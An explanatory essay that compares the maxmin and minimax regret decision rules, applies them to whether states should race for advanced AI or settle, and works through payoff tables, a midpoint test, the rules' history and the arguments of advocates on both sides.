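# Minimax regret versus maxmin in decisions about racing for advanced AI

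## The choice between racing and settling, and the two rules

Maxmin and minimax regret are two rules for choosing among options when the chooser has no agreed probabilities for the outcomes. Maxmin picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Statisticians worked out both rules around 1950, and infrastructure planners still use them. The rules give the same answer on many problems, but they can give opposite answers on whether a state or company should race for advanced AI, and fairly small changes in the inputs determine whether they do.

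### Racing and settling

Racing here means trying to reach advanced AI first to gain a decisive lead, one large enough that rivals can no longer resist the leader. In much of the literature, advanced AI means artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Settling means agreeing that each side will hold back and receive a guaranteed share of the benefits. A government or a laboratory may face this choice.

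Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Heads of rival companies backed him, and an open letter signed by over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbent firms. Pacing is less than a settlement because it promises nobody a share, but it faces the same obstacle, since each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

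### Why the probabilities are in dispute

The obvious way to choose is to estimate how likely racing is to succeed, weight its good and bad results accordingly, and compare the average with what a settlement offers. Most formal work on the race does something similar. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each pick a development speed between zero and one. Once the more capable firm's technology exceeds a safety threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms know how that risk grows with the gap between the technology and the threshold, and each maximises its expected profit. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm can improve on by changing its own behaviour alone). When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, and in between both are possible. The result therefore depends heavily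 on the size of the risk, but in reality there is no record of past AI disasters from which to measure it.

Other treatments depend on the same kind of number. RAND, the American policy research organisation, models the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks, so the result depends on what the decision-maker believes. The risks include an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons in the hands of non-experts, and an escalating crisis between great powers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a decision matrix of expected values, one of which rises from 3 to 5 on the argument that deterrence and cooperation limit the risks. A reader who is not convinced by that argument can change the 5 back to 3. In the discussion under the LessWrong forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post's author notes that if the gain from winning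 is larger than the loss from losing, then at a very low probability of doom both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause.

Specialists disagree about which dangers to put first. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself, and whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mostly spread destructive capabilities more widely. A person can still write down a probability, but a firm figure for the odds of winning an AI race may be an example of what the econometrician Charles Manski calls "incredible certitude", a strong belief that lacks a credible foundation.

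In this situation, which decision theorists call deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on probabilities for the possible futures. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of hydrogen as a fuel for heating British homes. Whether it spreads will depend on government action, technology and public attitudes, and they see no reasonable way to attach probabilities to the scenarios for 2040 and beyond. Maxmin and minimax regret appeal to planners in such cases because neither rule requires probabilities.

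No published analysis of the AI race appears to apply minimax regret by name. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out both rules, but its subject is whether machines will outdo people at handling missing data. The application to racing below is therefore a reconstruction that combines rules from decision theory with options from the policy debate, and its numbers are only illustrative.

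### The two rules on one example

An option is something the chooser can do, and the menu is the list of options being compared. A future is one way the world might turn out that the chooser cannot pick; decision theorists call it a "state" or "state of nature". Each pair of an option and a future has a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is to the chooser. Dominitz and Manski explain that before applying either rule, a chooser should strike out any dominated option, meaning one for which some other option does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Nearly everybody accepts that step, but people disagree about how to choose among the remaining options, because each does better than any given alternative in some future.

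The payoff of option a in future t is u(a, t). Maxmin picks the option whose smallest payoff across the futures is largest. The regret of option a in future t is the best payoff that any option on the menu would have given in t, minus u(a, t). Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

The example has two options, race and settle, and two futures. In one, the race is winnable, and racing yields 100. In the other, the race fails, perhaps because a rival gets there first or the system escapes control, and racing yields 10. Settling yields 50 in both, since it guarantees a share.

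| Option | Payoff if the race is winnable | Payoff if the race fails | Worst payoff | Regret if winnable | Regret if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Settle | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A chooser who follows maxmin compares the worst payoffs, 10 from racing and 50 from settling, and settles. A chooser who follows minimax regret compares the largest regrets, 40 from racing and 50 from settling, and races. Both use the same table, and neither uses probabilities. Under maxmin, the chooser would still settle if the 100 were 60 or a million. Under minimax regret, the 100 matters because it determines how much a settler gives up in the winnable future.

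Someone willing to use probabilities would race if the chance of the winnable future exceeded four in nine, or about 44 per cent, the point at which the average payoff from racing equals 50. Two advisers who put that chance at 30 and 60 per cent would give opposite advice from identical payoffs, so anyone who relies on probabilities cannot set aside the dispute over them.

Anderson and Zachary assume a single moment of decision and a set of futures that the decision does not alter, and the table relies on the same simplifications. A real race would fit both assumptions poorly, most obviously because a rival may react to the choice.

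### The midpoint test

More generally, let w be the payoff of a won race, f the payoff of a failed one and s the payoff of the settlement, with w larger than f. If s is below f, racing is better in both futures, and if s is above w, settling is better in both. The case of interest is when s lies between f and w, because neither option dominates the other.

In that range the worst payoff from racing is f and the worst from settling is s, so maxmin always favours the settlement. For regret, the best choice in the winnable future is to race, which leaves the settler short by w − s. In the future where the race fails, the best choice is to settle, which leaves the racer short by s − f. Each option has no regret in the other future, so these are the two largest regrets. Minimax regret favours racing when

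s − f < w − s,

which rearranges to 2s < w + f, or

s < (w + f)/2.

The right-hand side is the average value of a won race and a failed one. Under this midpoint test, minimax regret favours settling if the settlement is worth more than the average and racing if it is worth less. The two rules therefore disagree exactly when s lies between f and the midpoint, the lower half of the range from a failed race to a won one.

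With w = 100 and f = 10, the midpoint is 55, so minimax regret narrowly favours racing over a settlement worth 50. If the settlement is worth 60, the regrets become 50 for racing and 40 for settling, and both rules favour settling. They also both favour settling if the settlement stays at 50 but the value of a failed race falls from 10 to −20, which lowers the midpoint to 40 and raises the regret of racing to 70. Lowering the value of winning to 80 instead has the same effect. Minimax regret therefore favours racing only if winning would gain more, relative to the settlement, than failing would lose.

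Maxmin uses only the ranking of the payoffs, but the midpoint test also depends on the size of the gaps between them, because regret is calculated by subtraction. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, make those gaps meaningful by reading payoffs as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a scale that economists build from a person's choices among lotteries. On that scale, the chooser values an outcome worth 55 the same as a fair coin flip between an outcome worth 100 and one worth 10. The midpoint test then comes down to whether the chooser would rather have the settlement or a fair coin flip between a won race and a failed one.

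Minimax regret requires no probabilities, but in a problem with two options and two futures, a chooser who follows it makes the same choice as one who maximizes expected payoff and treats the futures as equally likely.

Wald and Savage both let the chooser randomise, for example by flipping a coin and racing on heads, and this could change the advice. In the example, minimax regret then recommends racing with probability 5/9 and settling with probability 4/9, which lowers the largest expected regret to about 22. Maxmin still recommends settling, because any chance of racing lowers the expected payoff in the future where the race fails. It is hard to picture a government deciding its AI policy by lottery, and the comparison is easier to follow with two plain options, so "minimax regret favours racing" here assumes that the chooser must either race or settle.

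### Where the rules came from

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, proposed in 1939 that statisticians should think of their work as choosing what to do under uncertainty. A manufacturer who has inspected a sample of goods must accept or reject the whole lot, and either mistake causes a loss. Wald suggested choosing the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) developed the idea fully and defended it rather mildly, saying that it seemed "a reasonable solution" when a prior probability distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Wald also likened the problem to a game against Nature. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) relates that he thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if Nature were hostile, though he did not suppose that it was. Wald's rule minimises the maximum loss. When outcomes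 are measured as payoffs instead, the same rule maximises the minimum payoff, hence the name "maxmin".

In 1951 the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published Leonard Savage's informal exposition of Wald's 1950 book. Savage described decisions in terms of acts, states of the world and consequences, and his opening example was whether to carry an umbrella. The options, futures and payoffs above follow that scheme. He defined the loss from an act as the most that any act could have earned in the actual state of the world, minus what the chosen act earns. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the act whose largest possible loss is smallest.

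On Giocoli's account, Savage presented minimax regret as Wald's own principle and complained that Wald had failed to distinguish loss, the shortfall from the best payoff available in a given state, from negative income. The two coincide only where the best act in every state earns zero. Otherwise, Savage argued, minimising the largest negative income is "ultra-pessimistic", and in some cases no amount of experiment would lead the chooser to act differently than in complete ignorance. The distinction matters in the running example. Subtracting the best payoff available in each future gives scores of 0 and −40 for racing and −50 and 0 for settling, and maxmin applied to those figures favours racing. Later writers, including Dominitz and Manski, and Puppe and Schlag, credit maximin to Wald and minimax regret to Savage, who went on to reject minimax rules altogether.

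In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) objected that the word "regret" was charged with emotion and might suggest that the chooser necessarily finds out what the loss was. The second concern applies to racing, because a state that settles may never learn whether it could have won.

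## The case for maxmin, which favours settlement

Savage called Wald's rule ultra-pessimistic, but its defenders need not claim that it suits every decision. In *Maximin*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) considers it a poor rule for regulators in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, and finds it attractive only under certain conditions. Under some of these conditions, the worst case would weigh heavily even in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, for instance because it is very bad and not improbable. Another condition is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, much as in deep uncertainty. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* gives AI as a possible example.

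### Securing the best floor

The argument for maxmin is that a state may never recover from a failed race, and nobody can defend an estimate of the odds of success. The state therefore cannot calculate the average result of racing, but it can identify the worst result of each option, which in the running example is 10 for racing and 50 for settling. These minimums are the same whatever the odds, so a government can choose the option with the higher minimum without first resolving its advisers' dispute about the odds.

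This is not a proof. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) finds no clearly best way to choose among undominated actions, so a defender of maxmin has to explain why the worst outcome deserves so much attention here.

One reason to use maxmin is that some losses are irreversible. Someone who faces the same gamble many times can offset losses with gains, but a state that loses control of an advanced system has no later rounds in which to recover. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, he also advises them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. A settlement that the parties can end might serve as such an option, since a state that holds back now could still race once it knows more. But an expected-payoff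 chooser would also give up something to keep options open, so the value of doing so does not specifically support maxmin. It also counts against settling if a rival could use the delay to build an irreversible lead.

States may also care about survival above all else. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states put their own survival first. For such a state, the worst cases include being at an adversary's mercy and an outcome in which every state loses, such as human extinction, and racing could lead to either.

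*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model that also treats the two disasters as equally bad, but says this is probably unrealistic because states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Treating defeat as less bad than extinction raises the expected payoff of racing and, as the paper notes, could make defection more tempting when the chance of an AI catastrophe is low. Under maxmin, the same change favours settlement, because extinction becomes the single worst outcome, and a race that risks it has a lower minimum payoff than a settlement whose worst result is defeat by a human rival. This comparison fails if the rival, racing alone, could cause the same extinction.

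*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to focus on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding pessimistically because sharp probabilities are unavailable. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse scenarios extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The case for settlement here rests mainly on ambiguity aversion, so it would lose most of its force if a well-supported estimate of the odds became available. A very risk-averse government might still prefer to settle.

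### Using a range of probabilities

Plain maxmin assumes that the chooser knows nothing about the odds. Usually people know something, even if it is too little to settle on a single probability. In *Maxmin expected utility with a non-unique prior*, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) derive a version of the rule for this intermediate case from conditions on a person's preferences.

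Their starting point is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and urn B's mix is unknown. A person bets on a colour, draws one ball from an urn, and wins $100 if the colour matches. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think black has less than an even chance in B. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two chances must add up to one.

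Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person has too little information about urn B to form one probability, so considers a set of them and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over the set. If urn B might hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour has at worst a 30 per cent chance of winning, against 50 per cent with urn A. In symbols, where C is the set of probability distributions that the chooser considers possible, the value of option a is

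V(a) = min over P in C of Σ P(t) u(a, t),

where the sum runs over the futures t. The chooser takes the option with the highest V. The condition that does most to produce this rule is uncertainty aversion: a person who is indifferent between two bets must like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in urn B, for example, gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

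In the racing example, let p be the probability that the race is winnable. Racing then has an expected payoff of 10 + 90p, while settling yields 50 whatever p is. The choice depends on the range of values of p that the chooser considers plausible.

| Values of p taken seriously | Lowest expected payoff from racing | Payoff from settling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 per cent | 10 | 50 | Settle |
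| 30 to 60 per cent | 37 | 50 | Settle |
| 50 to 60 per cent | 55 | 50 | Race |
| 60 per cent only | 64 | 50 | Race |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives the same answer as plain maxmin when the probability range runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and becomes ordinary expected payoff when the range is a single value. Between these extremes, it moves towards maxmin as the range widens.

The settlement yields the same in both futures, so its value does not depend on p, and maxmin favours racing only if every probability in the range is above four in nine. If two advisers put the odds at 30 and 60 per cent, maxmin therefore favours the settlement. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational when it does at least as well on every probability in the set, and uses the lowest expected payoff to define subjective rationality. Neither racing nor settling is objectively rational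 here, because the advisers' estimates fall on either side of four in nine, but the settlement has the higher lowest expected payoff.

Maxmin does not specify which probabilities belong in the set. A hawk could exclude 30 per cent as defeatist and a dove could add 10 per cent, and they would then disagree about the range instead of the odds. Still, agreeing on a range is easier than agreeing on a number, and the recommendation changes only when the lower end of the range crosses 44 per cent.

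### Why no state can be confident of winning

The main question is then how low the odds of winning might plausibly be. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that no state can have justified confidence in winning an AI race and that this will not change soon. He says that experts disagree even about what current systems can do, and that new algorithms keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power. AI is also doing more of the work of developing AI, which makes unexpected leaps more likely. States know little about their rivals' progress. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it came to light in 2023. Secrecy can even keep a government's own analysts from knowing how far ahead it is. No one can say whether these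 uncertainties will shrink or grow.

A technical lead may also fail to produce a military one. Drexler points out that systems which do well in controlled settings often fail against an adversary, and that a conflict between AI systems might involve weapons and tactics nobody has seen. *Against racing to AGI* also doubts that the winner would gain a decisive lead. If so, the 100 in the example overstates what a state gains by arriving first.

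Drexler adds that becoming confident would itself be dangerous, because a state that believed it was losing might see an existential threat and respond in extreme ways. One possibility he raises is a nuclear explosion high above the sea off a rival's coast, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. The temptation to do something like this grows as the leader's advantage becomes clearer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a formal model. When two states are sure that superintelligence is achievable and have a low enough aversion to catastrophe, the one behind becomes desperate and the one ahead becomes self-confident. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational under more conditions, because neither side is certain that it could win the sprint.

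Being unsure of winning does not by itself mean that a state should settle. A government that gives itself a 60 per cent chance of winning is hardly confident, yet racing still has the higher average payoff in the running example. Drexler's conclusion needs a further premise about what is at stake, which he supplies in a later essay, *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). He assigns +95 to each side if both cooperate. If only one side seeks domination, it gets +100 and the other gets −100. If both do, each faces an uncertain result, written "±100?".

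On those figures, a racer who can only get +100 or −100 needs a 97.5 per cent chance of winning before the average exceeds 95, so anything short of high confidence rules racing out. Drexler does not appeal to maxmin, and his payoffs make it unnecessary, because minimax regret also favours settling when the midpoint between winning and losing is 0, far below 95. The weak point is the small gap between 95 and 100, which depends on his view that a larger share matters little once AI has made everyone vastly richer. He admits that the figures may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary or regaining "sacred national soil".

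The case for settlement needs maxmin when winning is worth considerably more than the settlement. The uncertainty Drexler describes then shows only that nobody can rule out poor odds, and concluding from this that one should settle requires a rule that gives priority to the worst case. Irreversibility strengthens the case for such a rule, because the unknowns will probably persist "until it’s too late to change course", as Drexler warns in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

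In his example, maxmin also favours settlement only if the share is guaranteed. A state that cooperates while its rival seeks domination gets −100, which is also the worst result of seeking domination itself, so maxmin ranks the two options equally unless something secures the rival's cooperation. Drexler's proposals for securing it include inspection regimes that reveal agreed facts about weapons while protecting other secrets, and the large-scale deployment of verifiably defensive systems. It is uncertain how well such measures would work, and a settlement that can break has a worst case below the 50 in the example.

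### What maxmin ignores

Maxmin still favours settling if winning is worth 10,000 instead of 100, whereas someone maximising expected payoff would race at any chance of success above about one in 250 (40/9,990). If winning is worth 100 and the settlement only 11, a maxmin chooser would still settle, giving up 89 in the future where the race is winnable to gain 1 in the future where it fails.

Puppe and Schlag illustrate the standard objection with a smaller table.

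| Option | Payoff in future 1 | Payoff in future 2 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Maxmin selects A2, giving up ten units in future 2 to gain one in future 1. Puppe and Schlag find this especially problematic if future 1 can yield only 0 or 1 and future 2 always yields at least 10. Maxmin then ignores future 2 entirely, although a rule that ignored future 1 instead would satisfy the usual axioms equally well. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms single out maxmin again once the ranges of possible payoffs in the two futures overlap.

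The racing example falls just short of that condition if the listed payoffs are the only possible ones. A winnable race leads to 50 or 100 and a failing one to 10 or 50, so the ranges share only a single value, which Puppe and Schlag show is not enough. A maxmin planner could reasonably answer that the real ranges overlap. A state capable of winning might suffer an accident that leaves it with 30, and one such possibility would be enough to meet the condition.

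If the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a planner also cannot defend choosing A2 by saying that the one extra unit could be the difference between survival and ruin. The utilities already reflect how much each outcome matters, so if the step from 0 to 1 is vital, the planner should have given it a larger number.

A better reply is that A1 has the higher expected payoff only if future 2 has a probability above one in eleven. Anyone who finds A2 absurd is probably assuming that future 2 is at least that likely. If there is evidence for this assumption, the planner can put it into Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which will then choose A1. If there is none, the critic has no basis for saying that the ten units are worth the risk.

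The same reply is harder to defend for racing when the prize is very large. If winning is worth 10,000, a planner who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler settles only if they take seriously a chance of success below one in 250. Drexler's reasons for doubt make it hard to claim a 90 per cent chance, or even 44 per cent, but they are much weaker grounds for thinking that a leading state cannot rule out a chance as low as one in 250.

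## The case for minimax regret, which can favour racing

Minimax regret takes account of the size of the prize. If winning is worth 10,000 and the settlement 50, a state that settles when it could have won falls 9,950 short of what it could have had. The rule compares that shortfall with the 40 by which a failed race falls short of settling. A defender of the rule can agree, without being an optimist, that a chooser without probabilities should guard against the worst, and argue that this means guarding against the worst mistake, even where another outcome is worse in itself.

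### Leaving out what no option can change

Anderson and Zachary make the general argument for minimax regret with a scenario in which a disaster makes every option more expensive than it would be in any other scenario. A planner who minimises the largest cost, which is maxmin stated in costs, must then pick the option that costs least in the disaster, even if the options barely differ there and differ greatly everywhere else. Anderson and Zachary do not think it sensible to give up large gains in most scenarios for a tiny improvement in one.

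Suppose a natural pandemic might ruin the state whether it races or settles, and that otherwise racing would give it a payoff of 2 and settling a payoff of 1.

| Option | Race is winnable | Race fails | Pandemic | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Settle | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

Maxmin favoured settling in the original example but now favours racing, because the worst payoff from racing is 2 and the worst from settling is 1. If the pandemic payoffs were swapped, it would favour settling again. The largest regrets are 40 and 50 either way, since a wrong choice loses at most 1 unit in the pandemic. A maxmin chooser could leave the pandemic off the list as unrelated to AI, but maxmin itself gives no reason to do so.

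Regret also leaves out costs that depend on the future but not on the choice. In Anderson and Zachary's hydrogen heating example, a planner deciding how much electricity generating capacity to build has no influence over the cost of hydrogen infrastructure, but under a minimax cost rule that cost could critically affect the decision. Such costs are also often hard to estimate, which is another reason to use only the differences between options within each scenario.

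Something similar could happen with racing. Suppose that AI powerful enough to make the race winnable would also cause unemployment costing every state 60, whether it led or settled. In the winnable future, racing would then yield 40 and settling −10. The worst payoff from settling would fall below the 10 from a failed race, so maxmin would switch to racing because of a loss that neither option prevents. The regrets would stay the same, because an amount k(t) added to every payoff in future t cancels out:

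[max over b of u(b, t) + k(t)] − [u(a, t) + k(t)] = max over b of u(b, t) − u(a, t).

A government using minimax regret would therefore not need to estimate the unemployment cost, provided that its choice did not affect that cost. If settling gave the state time to retrain workers, for example, the cost would differ between the options and would enter the regrets.

Expected payoff has the same property. Anderson and Zachary point out that minimising expected regret always gives the same choice as minimising expected cost. Someone with good probabilities would ignore the unemployment cost, and minimax regret lets someone without probabilities ignore it too. This is probably the best general reason to prefer it to maxmin. Minimax regret also has an axiomatic defence, comparable to the one Gilboa and Schmeidler give for their own rule. Anderson and Zachary cite the economist Jörg Stoye, who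 gives eight conditions that only minimax regret satisfies in full, though these conditions allow the choice to depend on which options are available.

### A test with random costs

Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on randomly generated problems, each with three options and two equally likely scenarios. They drew each of the six costs independently from the range 0 to 1. The options chosen by minimising the largest cost had an average cost of 12/35, or 0.3429. The exact average for minimax regret was very hard to derive, but they estimated it by simulation at 0.3286, about 4 per cent lower.

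For comparison, choosing an option at random would give an average cost of 0.5, and always choosing the option with the lowest average cost would give 0.325. Minimax regret therefore comes very close to the best possible score, but minimising the largest cost does nearly as well.

The set-up also helps minimax regret. The score gives the two scenarios equal weight, as minimax regret in effect does when there are only two options. A third option weakens that match but does not remove it. If Anderson and Zachary had scored each rule by the largest cost it risked, maxmin could not have lost, because it minimises that cost. Spreading costs evenly between 0 and 1 also leaves out the rare, ruinous outcome that leads people to maxmin. The test shows that maxmin's caution makes it do worse on ordinary problems, which a defender of maxmin could accept when survival is at stake.

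### Regret with a range of probabilities

Because minimax regret takes account of the prize, it faces an objection that mirrors the one against maxmin. Someone who wants a state to race only has to describe a large enough prize. If winning is worth 10,000, the rule favours racing even if the chance of a winnable race is one in a thousand, whereas on expected payoff a state should settle at any chance below about one in 250.

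The remedy resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Anderson and Zachary set out a general form of the minimax rules that also covers regret. The chooser finds each option's highest expected regret over the set of plausible probabilities, then picks the option for which this is lowest. In the running example, if p is the chance that the race is winnable, the expected regret is 40(1 − p) from racing and 50p from settling.

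| Values of p taken seriously | Highest expected regret from racing | Highest expected regret from settling | Minimax regret | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 per cent | 40 | 50 | Race | Settle |
| 10 to 60 per cent | 36 | 30 | Settle | Settle |
| 30 to 60 per cent | 28 | 30 | Race | Settle |
| 50 to 60 per cent | 20 | 30 | Race | Race |

The two rules would therefore still lead to different choices when the advisers put the odds at 30 and 60 per cent. Maxmin uses only the lower estimate, but minimax regret uses both, since the higher one determines how much a settler stands to lose. The margin is narrow. If the more pessimistic adviser said 20 per cent instead of 30, the maximum regret from racing would rise to 32 and both rules would favour settling.

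Using a range of probabilities also deals with the inflated prize. If winning is worth 10,000 and the chance of a winnable race is at most one in a thousand, the highest expected regret is about 10 from settling and 40 from racing, so the state should settle. But the chooser then has to defend an upper limit on that chance, and minimax regret appealed to planners because they could use it without one.

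### Why settling could be the bigger mistake

The argument for racing is that a state which gives up a decisive lead may never get it back. The case for maxmin also relied on an irreversible loss, that of a failed race. Minimax regret compares the sizes of the two losses, which in the running example are 50 for settling wrongly and 40 for racing wrongly.

The recommendation to race depends heavily on whether a follower can catch up. Settling has a regret of 50 only if a state that settles and later discovers that it could have won is stuck with its share. If it could rejoin the race and recover more than 10 of the 50, its regret would fall below 40, and minimax regret would favour settling.

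Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, on why a lead in AI may be "never recoverable". When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building them faster. Brose argues that AI is different because a better system helps to build the next one, so the leader improves faster than the follower.

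The evidence so far only partly supports this. Svab (2026), in *Is America Winning The AI Race?*, consulted ten defence and cybersecurity experts, and most agreed that the United States leads in the most advanced models, computing power and chip quality. But Chinese developers have produced models that rival the best Western ones at a fraction of the cost, partly through distillation (training a model to imitate another model's output), so a follower that can copy the leader is not permanently behind. Brose could reply that he is describing a later stage, when AI does most of the work of improving AI and a copy is out of date by the time it is finished. Nobody has yet observed a race at that stage, so his claim remains a forecast.

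Minimax regret can favour racing even if the race is probably not winnable. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the usual American case for racing into four claims: AI that gives a state a decisive lead is possible, it would be good for the United States to have that lead, the United States can get there soon enough to justify the investment, and racing remains its best bet even after rivals react. He doubts the third claim, partly because nobody knows under what conditions AI would start to improve itself rapidly. That doubt would count heavily in an expected-payoff calculation, but under minimax regret without a range of probabilities, a winnable race only has to be plausible enough to include in the list of futures. Drexler's argument that no state can be confident of winning has the same limitation, because a state without that confidence usually cannot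 rule out winning.

### Advocates who argue from what might be lost

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*: "If America and her allies fail to win this race, we risk it all." He thinks that if AI progress becomes very fast, a lead of months could be decisive and permanent. He therefore calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful".

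The argument came up again in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes a reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that a moratorium would therefore "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

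James Pethokoukis, who wrote that reply, later made the comparison with another possible world explicit. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. Sexton (2025), in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares two possible mistakes, arguing that building superintelligence is risky but "Letting China build it first is even riskier."

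American officials have used similar language. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in June that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were worried about China eroding the American lead. Svab quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Most of Svab's ten experts took a less apocalyptic view, though they did not play down the situation. Jay Clayton rejected a pause a few days before President Trump named him in October to lead a new federal Super Intelligence Force. He argued that it would be unsound to back away while other countries developed the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI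 For All'* (2026) reported that Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

Heads of AI companies made the argument earlier, and some have since become more cautious. Mateusz quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI warning the Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry until China made faster progress, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang saying the same month that the country had to "move fastest". In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for pacing, and Altman was among those who backed him. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they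 are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He asked researchers to depart from the "default path", which falls well short of proposing a settlement.

These people compare what would follow from holding back with what the country could otherwise have had, which is the comparison regret is based on. But none of them appeals to minimax regret, lists the futures or calculates the largest shortfall for each option. People may just tend to think in terms of regret. Anderson and Zachary mention regret theory in psychology, which holds that people consider what might have happened as well as what did and will give up some expected return to avoid regret, though researchers dispute how well the evidence supports it.

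Several of the statements also fit maxmin. Bessent's remark is about how bad a Chinese victory would be, and anyone who thinks holding back could lead to the worst outcome can reject it without calculating regret. Suppose the alternative to racing is a halt by one side, which yields 0 in the winnable future, because the rival takes the lead, and 50 in the other. Halting then has a worst payoff of 0 and a largest regret of 100, compared with 10 and 40 for racing, so both rules favour racing. The American Enterprise Institute was arguing against a one-sided moratorium of this kind. So was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, when it opposed a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026).

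Minimax regret adds to the case for racing only when a real settlement is available and a state's share of it is worth more than a failed race. Most advocates of racing say little about that case. Mateusz observes that they usually claim China would race whatever the United States did, which makes diplomacy look pointless, and do not argue that racing would beat an agreement that held. Aschenbrenner argues that no agreement would hold, because a state that cheated on AI might need only a few months to win outright, whereas Cold War treaties left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. If he is right, the guaranteed share of 50 does not exist and the case for racing does not depend on which rule a state uses.

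### What the argument needs

If a settlement would hold, minimax regret favours racing only if the share is worth less than the midpoint between a won race and a failed one. Advocates of racing mostly try to show this by stressing how much winning is worth, which raises the midpoint. They say less about the value of a failed race, which affects the midpoint just as much.

If a state races and ends up in a war, or loses control of what it has built, its regret is the difference between that outcome and the settlement it turned down. If winning is worth 100 and the settlement 50, minimax regret stops favouring racing once a failed race is worth less than 0. An advocate of racing therefore has to argue both that victory would be valuable and that failure would be bearable. Sexton's comparison of the two risks at least addresses this, but it compares building superintelligence only with letting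 China build it first, and leaves out the possibility that neither country builds it.

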